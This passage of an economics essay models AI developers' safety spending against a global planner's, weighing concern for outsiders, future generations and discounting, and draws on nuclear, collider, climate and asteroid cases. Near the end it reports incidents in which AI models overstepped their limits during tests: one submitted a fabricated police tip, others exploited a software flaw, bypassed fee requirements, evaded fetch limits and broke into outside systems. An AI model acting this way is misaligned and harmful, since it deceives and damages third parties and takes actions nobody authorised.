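Waiting exposes the developer and everybody else to the same risk of dying in the meantime, but only the developer pays for safety spending. Fear of death can increase that spending only by raising L. Suppose the founder of the $1 trillion company in the spending model controls its budget and consumes a hundred times as much as the average American. By Jones's figures, the founder's remaining 40 years of life are worth about $110 billion when γ is 2. Adding this to L lowers the remaining risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent.

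This result is sensitive to γ. If γ is 3, the founder's life is worth about $10 trillion by the same method, and the remaining risk falls to 0.09 percent. But a planner who valued each of the world's 8.2 billion lives at just $1 million would leave a risk of about one in 800,000. Even a founder with an extreme fear of death would spend too little by this standard, because that fear accounts only for the founder's own life.

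### Concern for other people

The developers in these calculations are purely selfish, which few people are. Suppose that a developer gives other people's losses a weight of a, where 0 means that it ignores them and 1 means that it counts them like its own. It then acts as if it stood to lose

L + a(D − L).

In the exponential spending model, its remaining risk is higher than the planner's by a factor of

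D/(L + a(D − L)).

If L is 1, D is 100 and a is 0.1, the developer acts as if its loss were 10.9, and the ratio falls from 100 to about 9. The next table shows the effect of different weights for a $1 trillion company and a $100 trillion disaster.

| Weight on other people's losses | Loss that the developer counts | Risk compared with the planner's | Safety spending | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
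| 0 | $1 trillion | 100 times | $23 billion | 1% |
| 0.01 | $2 trillion | 50 times | $30 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | $10.9 trillion | 9 times | $47 billion | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | $50.5 trillion | 2 times | $62 billion | 0.02% |
| 1 | $100 trillion | The same | $69 billion | 0.01% |

Even slight concern for other people greatly reduces the risk a developer leaves. Compared with a selfish developer, one that counts a stranger's loss at a hundredth of its own halves the risk, and one that counts it at a tenth cuts the risk by nine tenths. The ratio of a selfish developer's risk to the planner's grows without limit as the number of victims rises. If the developer gives other people's losses a weight of a, the ratio stays below 1/a, so a weight of 0.1 keeps the risk below ten times the planner's, however large the disaster. Fear for one's own life cannot limit the ratio, because that fear is the same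 whether a thousand other people would die or eight billion.

Concern for others also affects the decision to launch, since a developer that cares about people's losses presumably cares about their gains too. In the monopoly example with D at 200, the selfish firm's limit was 33 percent and the planner's was 5 percent. Giving other people's gains and losses a weight of 0.1 lowers the firm's limit to 8 percent. When D is only 10, the selfish firm is too cautious, and the same weight raises its limit from 33 to 40 percent, closer to the planner's 50.

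These figures assume that the developer cares equally about everyone else. If it gives its compatriots' losses a weight of 0.1 and foreigners' losses no weight, and three quarters of the $100 trillion loss falls abroad, it acts as if its own loss were $3.4 trillion. It then leaves 29 times as much risk as the planner, instead of 9 times.

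## The loss to future generations

So far, D has covered only the losses of people now alive, so a developer that gave those losses full weight would have no cost gap by that measure. But if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be born afterwards. Some philosophers think this is by far the worst thing about extinction, and others think it is no loss to anybody. If F is the additional loss to future people, the full loss is D + F.

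### Why future people differ from other outsiders

People alive now have some influence over a developer, even one that doesn't care about them. They can pay for a safer product, vote for stricter rules, sue for damages or, if they live abroad, press their government to retaliate. Someone who would be born in 2150 can do none of this before the launch, and will never exist if the launch kills everyone.

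*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) describes safety from such disasters as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A country that pays for it keeps only a small part of the benefit. Even a world state would keep only a small part, because most of the beneficiaries don't exist yet. Future people would pay "astronomical sums" for a little more care, but nobody can trade with them. A joint project of all countries would therefore bring D/L down to 1 but still ignore F.

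Future people also lose little from a delay. In the monopoly model, the gains customers miss while a developer tests its system can offset the cost gap. But somebody born in 2150 misses almost nothing if the technology arrives in 2060 instead of 2030, provided it does arrive. Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" on the timescale of humanity's whole future. Counting F therefore makes a planner more patient as well as more willing to spend.

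### Two planners

The global planner can count either everyone now alive (a present planner) or everyone who will ever live (a long-term planner).

Most of the conclusions so far depend only on the present planner. The company in the first example spends too little on safety even if future people count for nothing, and so does a state that ignores foreigners. A developer serving all living people would still take too much risk by the long-term planner's standard. In the earlier example where research removes a tenth of the risk each year, an average living person does best if the developer launches when the risk has fallen to 20 percent. Somebody who wants humanity to survive would wait until it is about 1 percent.

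In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals, which it is for the present planner. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With today's population, the smaller war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the larger one would kill another 82 million. The present planner would put almost the same effort into preventing either war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history.

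The two planners would also set different priorities. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5 percent, the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1 percent, and the chance that AI does so at 10 percent. With the same budget, a long-term planner would probably spend less than a present planner on preventing nuclear war and more on reducing AI risk.

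### Whether possible people count

Bostrom uses a simple version of the impersonal view, in which a life of a given quality and length has the same value whenever it happens and whether or not the person exists yet, and two such lives are worth twice as much as one. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10^16 more lives, over a million for each person now alive. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. An estimate that includes minds running on computers across the reachable universe gives at least 10^52 lives. F can also be enormous without extinction, for example if an AI system leaves people alive but permanently prevents them from building a good future.

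The main objection is that this view demands too much of the living. By the calculation above, a policy that led to 50 million deaths would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom replies in part that his principle, to maximise the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, is a rule of thumb that leaves room for other moral aims. He also admits that very large values and very small probabilities raise unsolved problems. Defenders of the view can add that the value of an outcome doesn't determine what anyone may do to bring it about. These replies limit what the long-term planner may impose on people, but they give no reason to set F at zero.

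The person-affecting view does imply that F is zero, at least for extinction. According to this view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but those who would have come later never exist, so they lose nothing. If so, the present planner's standard is the right one.

Parfit raised the best-known objection, called the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government stores nuclear waste cheaply, and the waste leaks after 300 years and kills thousands of people. The policy also changes where people work and whom they meet, so the people alive 300 years later would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the leak, the policy was worse for none of them, yet it seems clearly wrong.

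One reply is that whoever will exist should be as well off as possible, but nobody has a claim to be brought into existence. On this view, storing waste carelessly is wrong because there will be future people however it is stored, but the lives that an extinction prevents have no weight. Oddly, a disaster that left people poor for a thousand years would then add more to F than one that prevented the same people from existing, which would add nothing.

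The future still matters on the person-affecting view, because living people care about it. Bostrom notes that extinction would frustrate many of their strongest preferences. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. Counting such concerns increases a present planner's D, but not in proportion to the number of possible people.

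### Discounting

Economists usually give later benefits less weight than earlier ones, which shrinks F. Suppose that the world's population stays constant, that everybody now alive faces the same yearly chance of death and has 40 years left on average, and that the planner discounts each later year of life at a rate ρ. The full loss from extinction is then larger than the loss to the living by a factor of

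(D + F)/D = 1 + 1/(40ρ).

| Discount rate per year | Full loss compared with the loss to the living |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| 0.1% | 26 times |
| 1% | 3.5 times |
| 3% | 1.8 times |
| 7% | 1.4 times |

At a discount rate of 3 percent or more, the choice between the two planners hardly matters. Population growth would raise these figures if the planner added up everyone's welfare. With growth of 0.5 percent a year, the factor at a 1 percent discount rate is 7 instead of 3.5.

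One objection to discounting is that a death is no less bad because it happens later. At 3 percent a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now, or 2.6 million deaths in 500 years. Defenders can reply that lateness is not the only reason to discount. One other reason is that future people may never exist, because something else may wipe out humanity first. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent for this purpose, which Bostrom converts to 9.5 percent per century.

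A rate of zero also makes some comparisons impossible. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that a future in which humanity never dies out would then have infinite value, so it would always be better than one that ends, whatever happened to people alive now. With a positive rate, faster growth now can outweigh a later extinction. A constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year also avoids infinite value, because humanity can then expect to last another 1,000 years. But Bostrom thinks the risk could become extremely low once humanity has mastered the most dangerous technologies and settled other worlds. F would then be far larger than the table implies, even for a planner who discounts only for the risk of extinction.

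### What the living alone would justify

Jones at first leaves future generations out of the study of national spending. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's main case has a 1 percent risk that humanity goes extinct after ten years. Half of this risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part.

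| Case | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| Main case, with some weight on future people | 29.5% |

For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent. Lashkari puts American spending against climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP.

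The last row of the table adds one future generation as large as the present population. Each of its members counts for twice as much as a 40-year-old American, because a newborn has a whole life ahead. Jones describes the effect as equivalent to tripling the value of the lives at stake, which corresponds to a rate of 1.25 percent in the discounting formula. Spending almost doubles, and the remaining share of the avoidable risk falls from 33 to 13 percent, a factor of about 2.6. The reduction is less than threefold partly because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

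Across the 10 million simulations, the same weight on future people raises average optimal spending from 8.1 to 18.4 percent of GDP and lowers the share of simulations in which optimal spending is zero from 33 to 15 percent. Counting future people matters most in these cases because it can make a low risk worth reducing. By Jones's approximation, spending in the main case is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.33 percent, and tripling the loss lowers that threshold to about 0.11 percent.

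Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. Chevalier (2025) suggests in *Existential AI risk* that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens. If all governments did so together, they would come close to the present planner's choice, but a government acting alone would still have the usual gap between a state's own catastrophe cost and the global cost.

Shulman and Thornley ask what the American government should pay to protect Americans from global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. They assume that a set of measures costing less than $400 billion would lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest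 of the official values they cite, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80 percent of this benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, and the rest to children born in the meantime.

The weakest input is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in catastrophe risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours. They judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best estimate is a reduction of 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If only Americans alive today are counted, the benefits equal the cost at a reduction of 0.077 points, so the argument would fail if the measures were slightly less effective than the cautious 0.1-point assumption.

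Most of the money would go to biosecurity. The AI measures cost up to $10 billion, and the benefits to living Americans alone would cover that if the measures lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by one in 50,000. The case for spending on AI safety therefore depends much less on the assumption than the case for the whole package does.

If these estimates are roughly right, even a state that counts only its own citizens should spend heavily on safety. But some measures would still be worthwhile only if states shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

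### Why longtermism might have only a limited role

Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should ask governments to follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of the long-term planner's standard. A government that followed the planner's standard might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would never leave. Most voters would reject this, so a democracy could not keep such a policy for long.

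They also argue that the stricter standard would reduce the risk only a little further, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak destroys humanity's future. The total risk is then 1 percent. Safer research halves the chance of an outbreak, which removes half a percentage point. Early detection halves the chance that an outbreak destroys humanity's future. It would also remove half a point by itself, but after safer research it removes only a quarter of a point.

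Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization are an exception. They do little for most people now alive, so they would normally fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley would have longtermists persuade the public to want refuges, and have the government count what people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. A survey they cite suggests that persuasion might work. The share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23 to 50 percent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77 percent when the researchers also told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

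### How much each group adds to the shortfall

The exponential spending model can count the loss to living people separately from the loss to future people. Suppose that the disaster is human extinction and that each life is worth $1 million, a tenth of the American figure, since most people are much poorer than Americans. As before, the risk starts at 10 percent, and each $23 billion of safety spending cuts it by a factor of ten.

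| Whose losses count | Loss | Risk that remains | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | $23 billion |
| All Americans' | $343 trillion | 1 in 34,000 | $81 billion |
| Everyone's now alive | $8,200 trillion | 1 in 820,000 | $113 billion |
| Future people's too, with Jones's weight | $24,600 trillion | 1 in 2.5 million | $124 billion |
| Future people's too, discounted at 0.1% | $213,000 trillion | 1 in 21 million | $146 billion |
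| Those of 10^16 future people too | $10 billion trillion | 1 in a trillion | $253 billion |

The company spends $90 billion less than the present planner. Counting future people adds $11 billion to that shortfall with Jones's weight, $33 billion with a discount rate of 0.1 percent and $140 billion if all 10^16 lives count in full. Future people therefore account for between a tenth and three fifths of the company's total shortfall. For the American government, which already counts its own citizens, the share is between a quarter and four fifths. For a world government that served everyone alive, it would be the whole shortfall.

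Counting future people would barely change the probability of disaster in the company's case. The present planner would remove all but about one part in 8,000 of the company's 1 percent risk, so even the strictest long-term planner could lower it by only another 0.00012 percentage points. This supports Shulman and Thornley's claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much. But if 10^16 future lives count in full, the remaining risk of one in 820,000 is an expected loss of 12 billion lives, more than the world's present population. Removing nearly all of that risk would be well worth $140 billion.

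As the loss grows, the acceptable risk falls in proportion, but spending rises only with the logarithm of the loss, so a loss a million times as large requires six more steps of $23 billion. But with the slower formula used earlier, p0/(1 + kx), the present planner would spend about $2.9 trillion, and a planner who counted 10^16 future lives would want to spend about $3,200 trillion, or 25 years of the world's output. The critics of the long-term standard would then be right that it demands far more than the living could pay.

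If no amount of spending can remove all the risk, only delaying or cancelling the launch can reduce what remains. Growiec and Prettner find that if the risk of extinction cannot be eliminated, a planner would often prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour. The planner may prefer to develop it if rising consumption adds to wellbeing without limit. A planner who gives future people more weight would be more willing to refuse, but might also accept waiting centuries for a safe version, which would not benefit anyone now alive.

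## How states and laboratories have weighed harm to outsiders

Even slight concern for other people would remove most of the risk that a purely selfish developer would accept, so it matters how much weight real decision-makers give to outsiders. Nobody has yet developed advanced AI without rivals, so the nearest evidence comes from governments and laboratories that endangered or protected other people in different circumstances. These cases are most informative when the harm falls mainly on outsiders and the decision-makers understand the danger. Decision-makers who would suffer too may be cautious only to protect themselves, and those who underestimate the danger may be careless without being indifferent to outsiders.

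| Case | Who decided | Who bore the risk | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 1945 | The American government and its scientists | Everyone on Earth | Nobody else close to a bomb, but a war with Japan |
| Bikini tests, 1946 | The American president and armed forces | Islanders and the crews at the test | No other nuclear power |
| Brookhaven collider, around 2000 | Physicists, laboratory managers and the American government | Everyone on Earth | A later experiment planned in Europe |
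| Carbon costs, since 2010 | American presidents and their agencies | Mostly people abroad and people in the future | No race, but many other emitters |
| Asteroid defence, since 2005 | Congress and NASA | Everyone on Earth | None |
| AI models on outside websites, 2026 | Anthropic | The websites' owners and users | OpenAI and other AI companies |

### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

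While American physicists were designing the first atomic bombs, some of them worried that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team found ignition improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test, on 16 July 1945.

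Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the physicists' analysis convincing. Their main point was that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Emil Konopinski and his co-authors, who wrote up the analysis, conceded a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and thought further work highly desirable. They did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

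The well-known figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, by the novelist Pearl Buck. By Buck's account, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was higher than three in a million, and calculations then put it slightly lower. Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leader of the theoretical work, about the figure. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the interview. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure and did consider a risk of about that size borderline acceptable.

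Suppose the government had applied Compton's limit of three in a million. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, of whom 140 million were American, so the limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths, 420 of them American. The war had killed an average of about 9,000 American servicemen a month, so a bomb that shortened it by three months would save about 27,000. A government that counted only American lives could then have accepted a risk of about 190 in a million, and one that also counted foreigners' risk of burning could have accepted 12 in a million. These figures leave out the people the bomb would kill and the people in Asia whom a shorter war would save. Compton's limit is stricter than both, so it doesn't suggest that he ignored foreigners. It is much harder to defend if future generations count, and it is very lax by peacetime standards. Kent calculates that consistency with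 policy on radiation hazards would require a risk of global catastrophe no higher than about one in 10^15 a year, even with no weight on future lives.

The case resembles that of a sole developer because Germany had surrendered two months before the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of the earlier hurry to uncertainty about Germany's progress, and they quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. Germany's defeat did not slow the project, though. The government still had reasons to hurry without a rival bomb project, since the war with Japan went on and President Truman wanted a result before the Potsdam conference with Stalin, which opened the day after the test. It also had a selfish reason to be careful, because igniting the atmosphere would have killed Americans first.

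### A collider with no race to win

Half a century later, physicists faced a similar question in peacetime. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter it touched and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists who studied the danger had theoretical reasons to think it wasn't real, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend on theory. For instance, the Moon has survived similar collisions from cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years.

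Such evidence gives only an upper bound on the risk. Kent reports that the group that used the Moon as evidence first derived three bounds for ten years of operation, depending on its assumptions. It described the two weaker ones, about one in 50,000 and one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A one in 10,000 chance of killing six billion people amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent and others objected, the group removed the reassuring language, recalculated its weakest bound as one in 100,000, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. It then relied on the theoretical arguments, and Kent accepts that doing so may be defensible.

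The revised bound still allows for 60,000 expected deaths worldwide, but only 0.03 among the staff of a laboratory that employs 3,000 people. A laboratory that thought only of its own people could therefore find the bound reassuring, though the rest of the world should not. Kent suspects that the physicists were confused about what their numbers meant, and does not accuse them of selfishness. They also believed, on theoretical grounds, that the true risk was negligible.

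The episode shows that decision-makers can go ahead without calculating the expected harm, either to themselves or to the world. Kent found that nobody had seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. As Kent understood it, the American government authorised the collider partly on the basis of the original paper, and Brookhaven did not seek a new authorisation after the authors revised it. No rival was about to start first, so the laboratory could have paused to settle the question, losing some time and money but not scientific priority.

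### Bikini

Unlike the physicists at Brookhaven, who could not have escaped a strangelet, the officials who chose Bikini, a coral atoll in the Pacific, were thousands of miles from most of the harm they caused. In July 1946 the United States exploded two atomic bombs there to test their effect on warships. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949.

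The American navy governed the Marshall Islands, which it had captured from Japan. In February 1946 its governor asked the 167 people living on Bikini to leave temporarily, saying it was for the good of mankind. They agreed, although people under military government could hardly refuse. The navy took them to Rongerik, a smaller atoll with too little food. By 1948 they were close to starving, and the navy moved them again. The United States went on testing at Bikini until 1958. Some families returned around 1970, after the government had declared the atoll safe, but it removed them in 1978 because they had taken in too much radioactive caesium from local food.

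The government gave the islanders' lives some weight, since it moved them away before the explosions. Moving them was cheap, but finding them a place where they could feed themselves would have cost more, and the government did not do this properly even though nobody was racing it. The timetable was not rigid, as Truman had put the tests off by six weeks so that members of Congress could watch.

Two other explanations weaken the case as evidence of a cost gap. One is that officials expected the islanders to be away for only a short time and did not foresee how long the contamination would last. The other is that the government also took risks with its own people. Some 42,000 personnel took part in the tests, and after the second explosion, which was underwater, drenched the target ships in radioactive spray, the navy had sailors scrub them for about two weeks before it gave up. If officials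 were careless with American sailors too, their treatment of the islanders does not show how much less they valued foreigners.

There was also rivalry at Bikini, within the American military. The navy wanted to show that ships could survive an atomic attack, and the army's air force wanted to show that they could not, with both services' budgets at stake. Competition between parts of a government can persist even without foreign competitors. The worst contamination of inhabited islands came from a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, but the Soviet Union was a nuclear rival by then, so that accident is weaker evidence of what a sole developer would do.

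### What a ton of carbon dioxide costs, and to whom

Unlike the nuclear cases, American climate policy has official estimates of the harm both with and without foreigners counted. The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. A ton does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and most of that damage falls outside the United States.

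Under President Obama, an interagency group counted damage to the whole world. In 2017 the first Trump administration switched to damage within the United States and added a higher discount rate. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, compared the old and new estimates at the same discount rate. The first two rows below show its figures.

| Damage from a ton emitted in 2020 | Discount rate | Value |
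|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 3% | $50 |
| In the United States only | 3% | $7 |
| In the United States only | 7% | About $1 |

Leaving out harm to foreigners divided the estimate by seven. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent divided it by about seven again, because a dollar of damage in a hundred years counts for 5 cents today at 3 percent and a tenth of a cent at 7 percent. Only the first change concerns people abroad, so attributing the whole drop from $50 to $1 to their exclusion would overstate its effect about sevenfold.

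The discount rate can matter as much when the scope stays global. The Biden administration returned to counting worldwide damage in 2021, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency published new estimates of $120 a ton at 2.5 percent, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent. The $190 figure is not directly comparable with the earlier $50 because the agency also updated its climate damage models.

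The first two rows differ by a factor of 7, which is a D/L for climate change. It lies between the American ratios for an evenly spread disaster, 4 counting income and 24 counting lives. It is uncertain because the older models were not built to separate one country's damage from the rest. In 2010 the interagency group put the American share at 7 to 23 percent, which gives a ratio between about 4 and 14.

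Even using the global figure does not prove altruism, because its defenders argued that other countries would cut more if the United States did, and that damage abroad would come back through trade, migration and conflict. At a 3 percent discount rate, each ton avoided anywhere saves Americans $7. For an American cut to be worth $50 a ton to Americans alone, each ton cut at home would have to lead to about six more tons of cuts abroad. The United States emits about 13 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries emit nearly seven tons for each American ton and would have to cut their emissions by nearly the same percentage as the United States. Unless officials expected that, or thought the damage coming back from abroad was very large, their use of the global figure implied some concern for foreigners.

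Supporters of the domestic figure could cite guidance from 2003, when the White House budget office told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately. Courts did not settle the matter, though a federal appeals court accepted the global figure in 2016 and a federal judge in California rejected a domestic figure for methane in 2020.

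Since 2025 the government has largely stopped using either. In January of that year, President Trump disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates, calling the method politicised and poorly grounded in science. In May the budget office told agencies not to put a monetary value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. Most decisions therefore assign no monetary value even to the damage to Americans, which a purely self-interested state would count.

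These reversals followed elections, and no arms race or change in the science explains them. A state's concern for outsiders can therefore change during a long project, so a forecast of how a government would treat a dangerous AI system has to allow for who will be in office when the system is ready. These are official valuations, however, and a government can use a high carbon price on paper while doing little about emissions. The United States is also one emitter among many, so it controls only part of the harm.

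### Paying to stop asteroids

Asteroid defence is the reverse case, in which a country decides how much to pay to protect everyone, including itself. In 2005 Congress required NASA to find at least 90 percent of near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid by hitting it. The United States gives no rival an advantage by spending more on this, and nobody loses a profitable product by waiting.

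Chevalier uses the programme to test whether the United States spends as much on rare disasters as the official value of a life implies it should. By NASA's figures, the yearly risk is about 1 in 700,000 for an impact that could end civilisation and 1 in 20,000 for one that would cause mass casualties locally. The United States covers about 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so it would suffer about a fiftieth of the local impacts. The combined yearly risk to the country is about 2.4 in a million. Chevalier guesses that the programme has halved this risk. Over ten years, that would reduce the risk to each of 340 million Americans by about 12 in a million, saving about 4,100 expected lives.

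The cost was at most about $3 billion, or $0.75 million per life saved. Chevalier uses a benchmark of $7.5 million per life, taken from Jones's study of AI spending. At that value, the lives saved would have justified spending about $30 billion, ten times what the country paid.

This is a rough calculation, as Chevalier says. It assumes that every further dollar would buy as much safety as the first, and if the cheapest work came first, the implied value of a life is higher. It also treats a local impact as if it would kill every American. Dropping local impacts raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still only a sixth of the benchmark. But Chevalier counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction that may be permanent, and counting more years would lower the implied value.

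The cost gap cannot explain this shortfall, because the calculation leaves out foreigners. Even a government that cared only about Americans would want to spend more. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they find very small probabilities hard to judge. Americans seem unlikely to be indifferent, since in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey 60 percent of them thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it.

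Counting deaths worldwide would widen the shortfall. If an impact large enough to end civilisation killed all 8.2 billion people, halving that risk for ten years would save about 59,000 expected lives. Even at $1 million each, those lives would be worth $59 billion, about twenty times the American spending.

Other countries have mostly left asteroid defence to the United States. Chevalier generously estimates European spending at $193 million a year, compared with about $300 million for the United States in 2025, and finds almost none elsewhere. By these figures, a country with 4 percent of the world's people pays three fifths of the total. The programme is worth its cost to Americans alone, so this spending need not reflect generosity. NASA also could not protect only Americans, because forecasters may not know where an asteroid will land until very late. Foreigners therefore get the protection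 free, much as outsiders would benefit from a sole AI developer's efforts to save itself.

Chevalier expects free-riding to be a bigger problem for AI than for asteroid defence, because countries can profit from a dangerous AI system but not from an asteroid. Congress and the president maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budget but cut spending on AI risk.

### An AI company's tests on other people's websites

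More recent evidence comes from the AI companies, though on a very small scale. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model submitted a fabricated tip, posing as someone who might know about the case.

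The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. But neither the police nor the victim's family had agreed to take part in a test, and a more convincing tip could have wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company did not know about it for 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning, so most of the delay came from slow detection rather than from deciding whether to disclose the incident. The company still bears some responsibility because it chose how closely to monitor its tests, and better monitoring would mainly have protected outsiders.

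The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed token or fee requirements to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what they could fetch. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it notified each agency and briefed the White House. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company investigated itself and didn't say how many incidents it found or how many records it searched.

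Anthropic shut down the test that had produced the tip and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch similar actions. To protect outsiders, the company accepted that some of its tests would be less realistic, at least after the harm had happened.

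More serious incidents had come to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July but missed the fourth, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. It says it notified everyone affected.

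The company may have been slow to notice because outsiders bore the harm, but competition with other developers could also explain the weak monitoring, since staff who check old test records are not building the next model. So could ignorance, if nobody expected a model to submit the forms it was practising on. Telling these explanations apart would require a similar company without competitors, and there isn't one.

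Competition may also have made Anthropic more careful. Fortune (2026) reports that the company began its July review after its "bitter rival" OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A sole developer would be under less pressure to skimp on monitoring, but it would have no rival's mistakes to learn from. Customers who disliked its conduct also could not switch to another developer.

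## Making the developer bear or share more of the loss

A developer's concern for outsiders can disappear with the next election or the next chief executive, but the law can make the developer pay for the harm it does whether or not it cares. Suppose the $1 trillion company had to cover everybody else's losses from the $100 trillion catastrophe and somehow had the money. Its own loss would rise from L to D, so it would make the planner's choice and spend $69 billion on safety instead of $23 billion. A tax could have the same effect in advance if it equalled others' expected loss, p(x)(D − L), and so fell as the system became safer. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax.

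Both payments correct the safety budget, but they can make the developer too slow to launch. A developer that pays for all the harm and keeps only part of the benefit has a D/L of 1, which is below 1 + C.

### Where a firm's payments stop

No company could pay other people $99 trillion. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses how people behave when they could do more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would leave them owing $100,000 exactly like one that would leave them owing $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on its safety.

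In the first example, liability adds nothing to the company's loss, L, because the catastrophe already destroys the company's whole value. Liability changes the company's behaviour only if the company would otherwise have some value left after the catastrophe.

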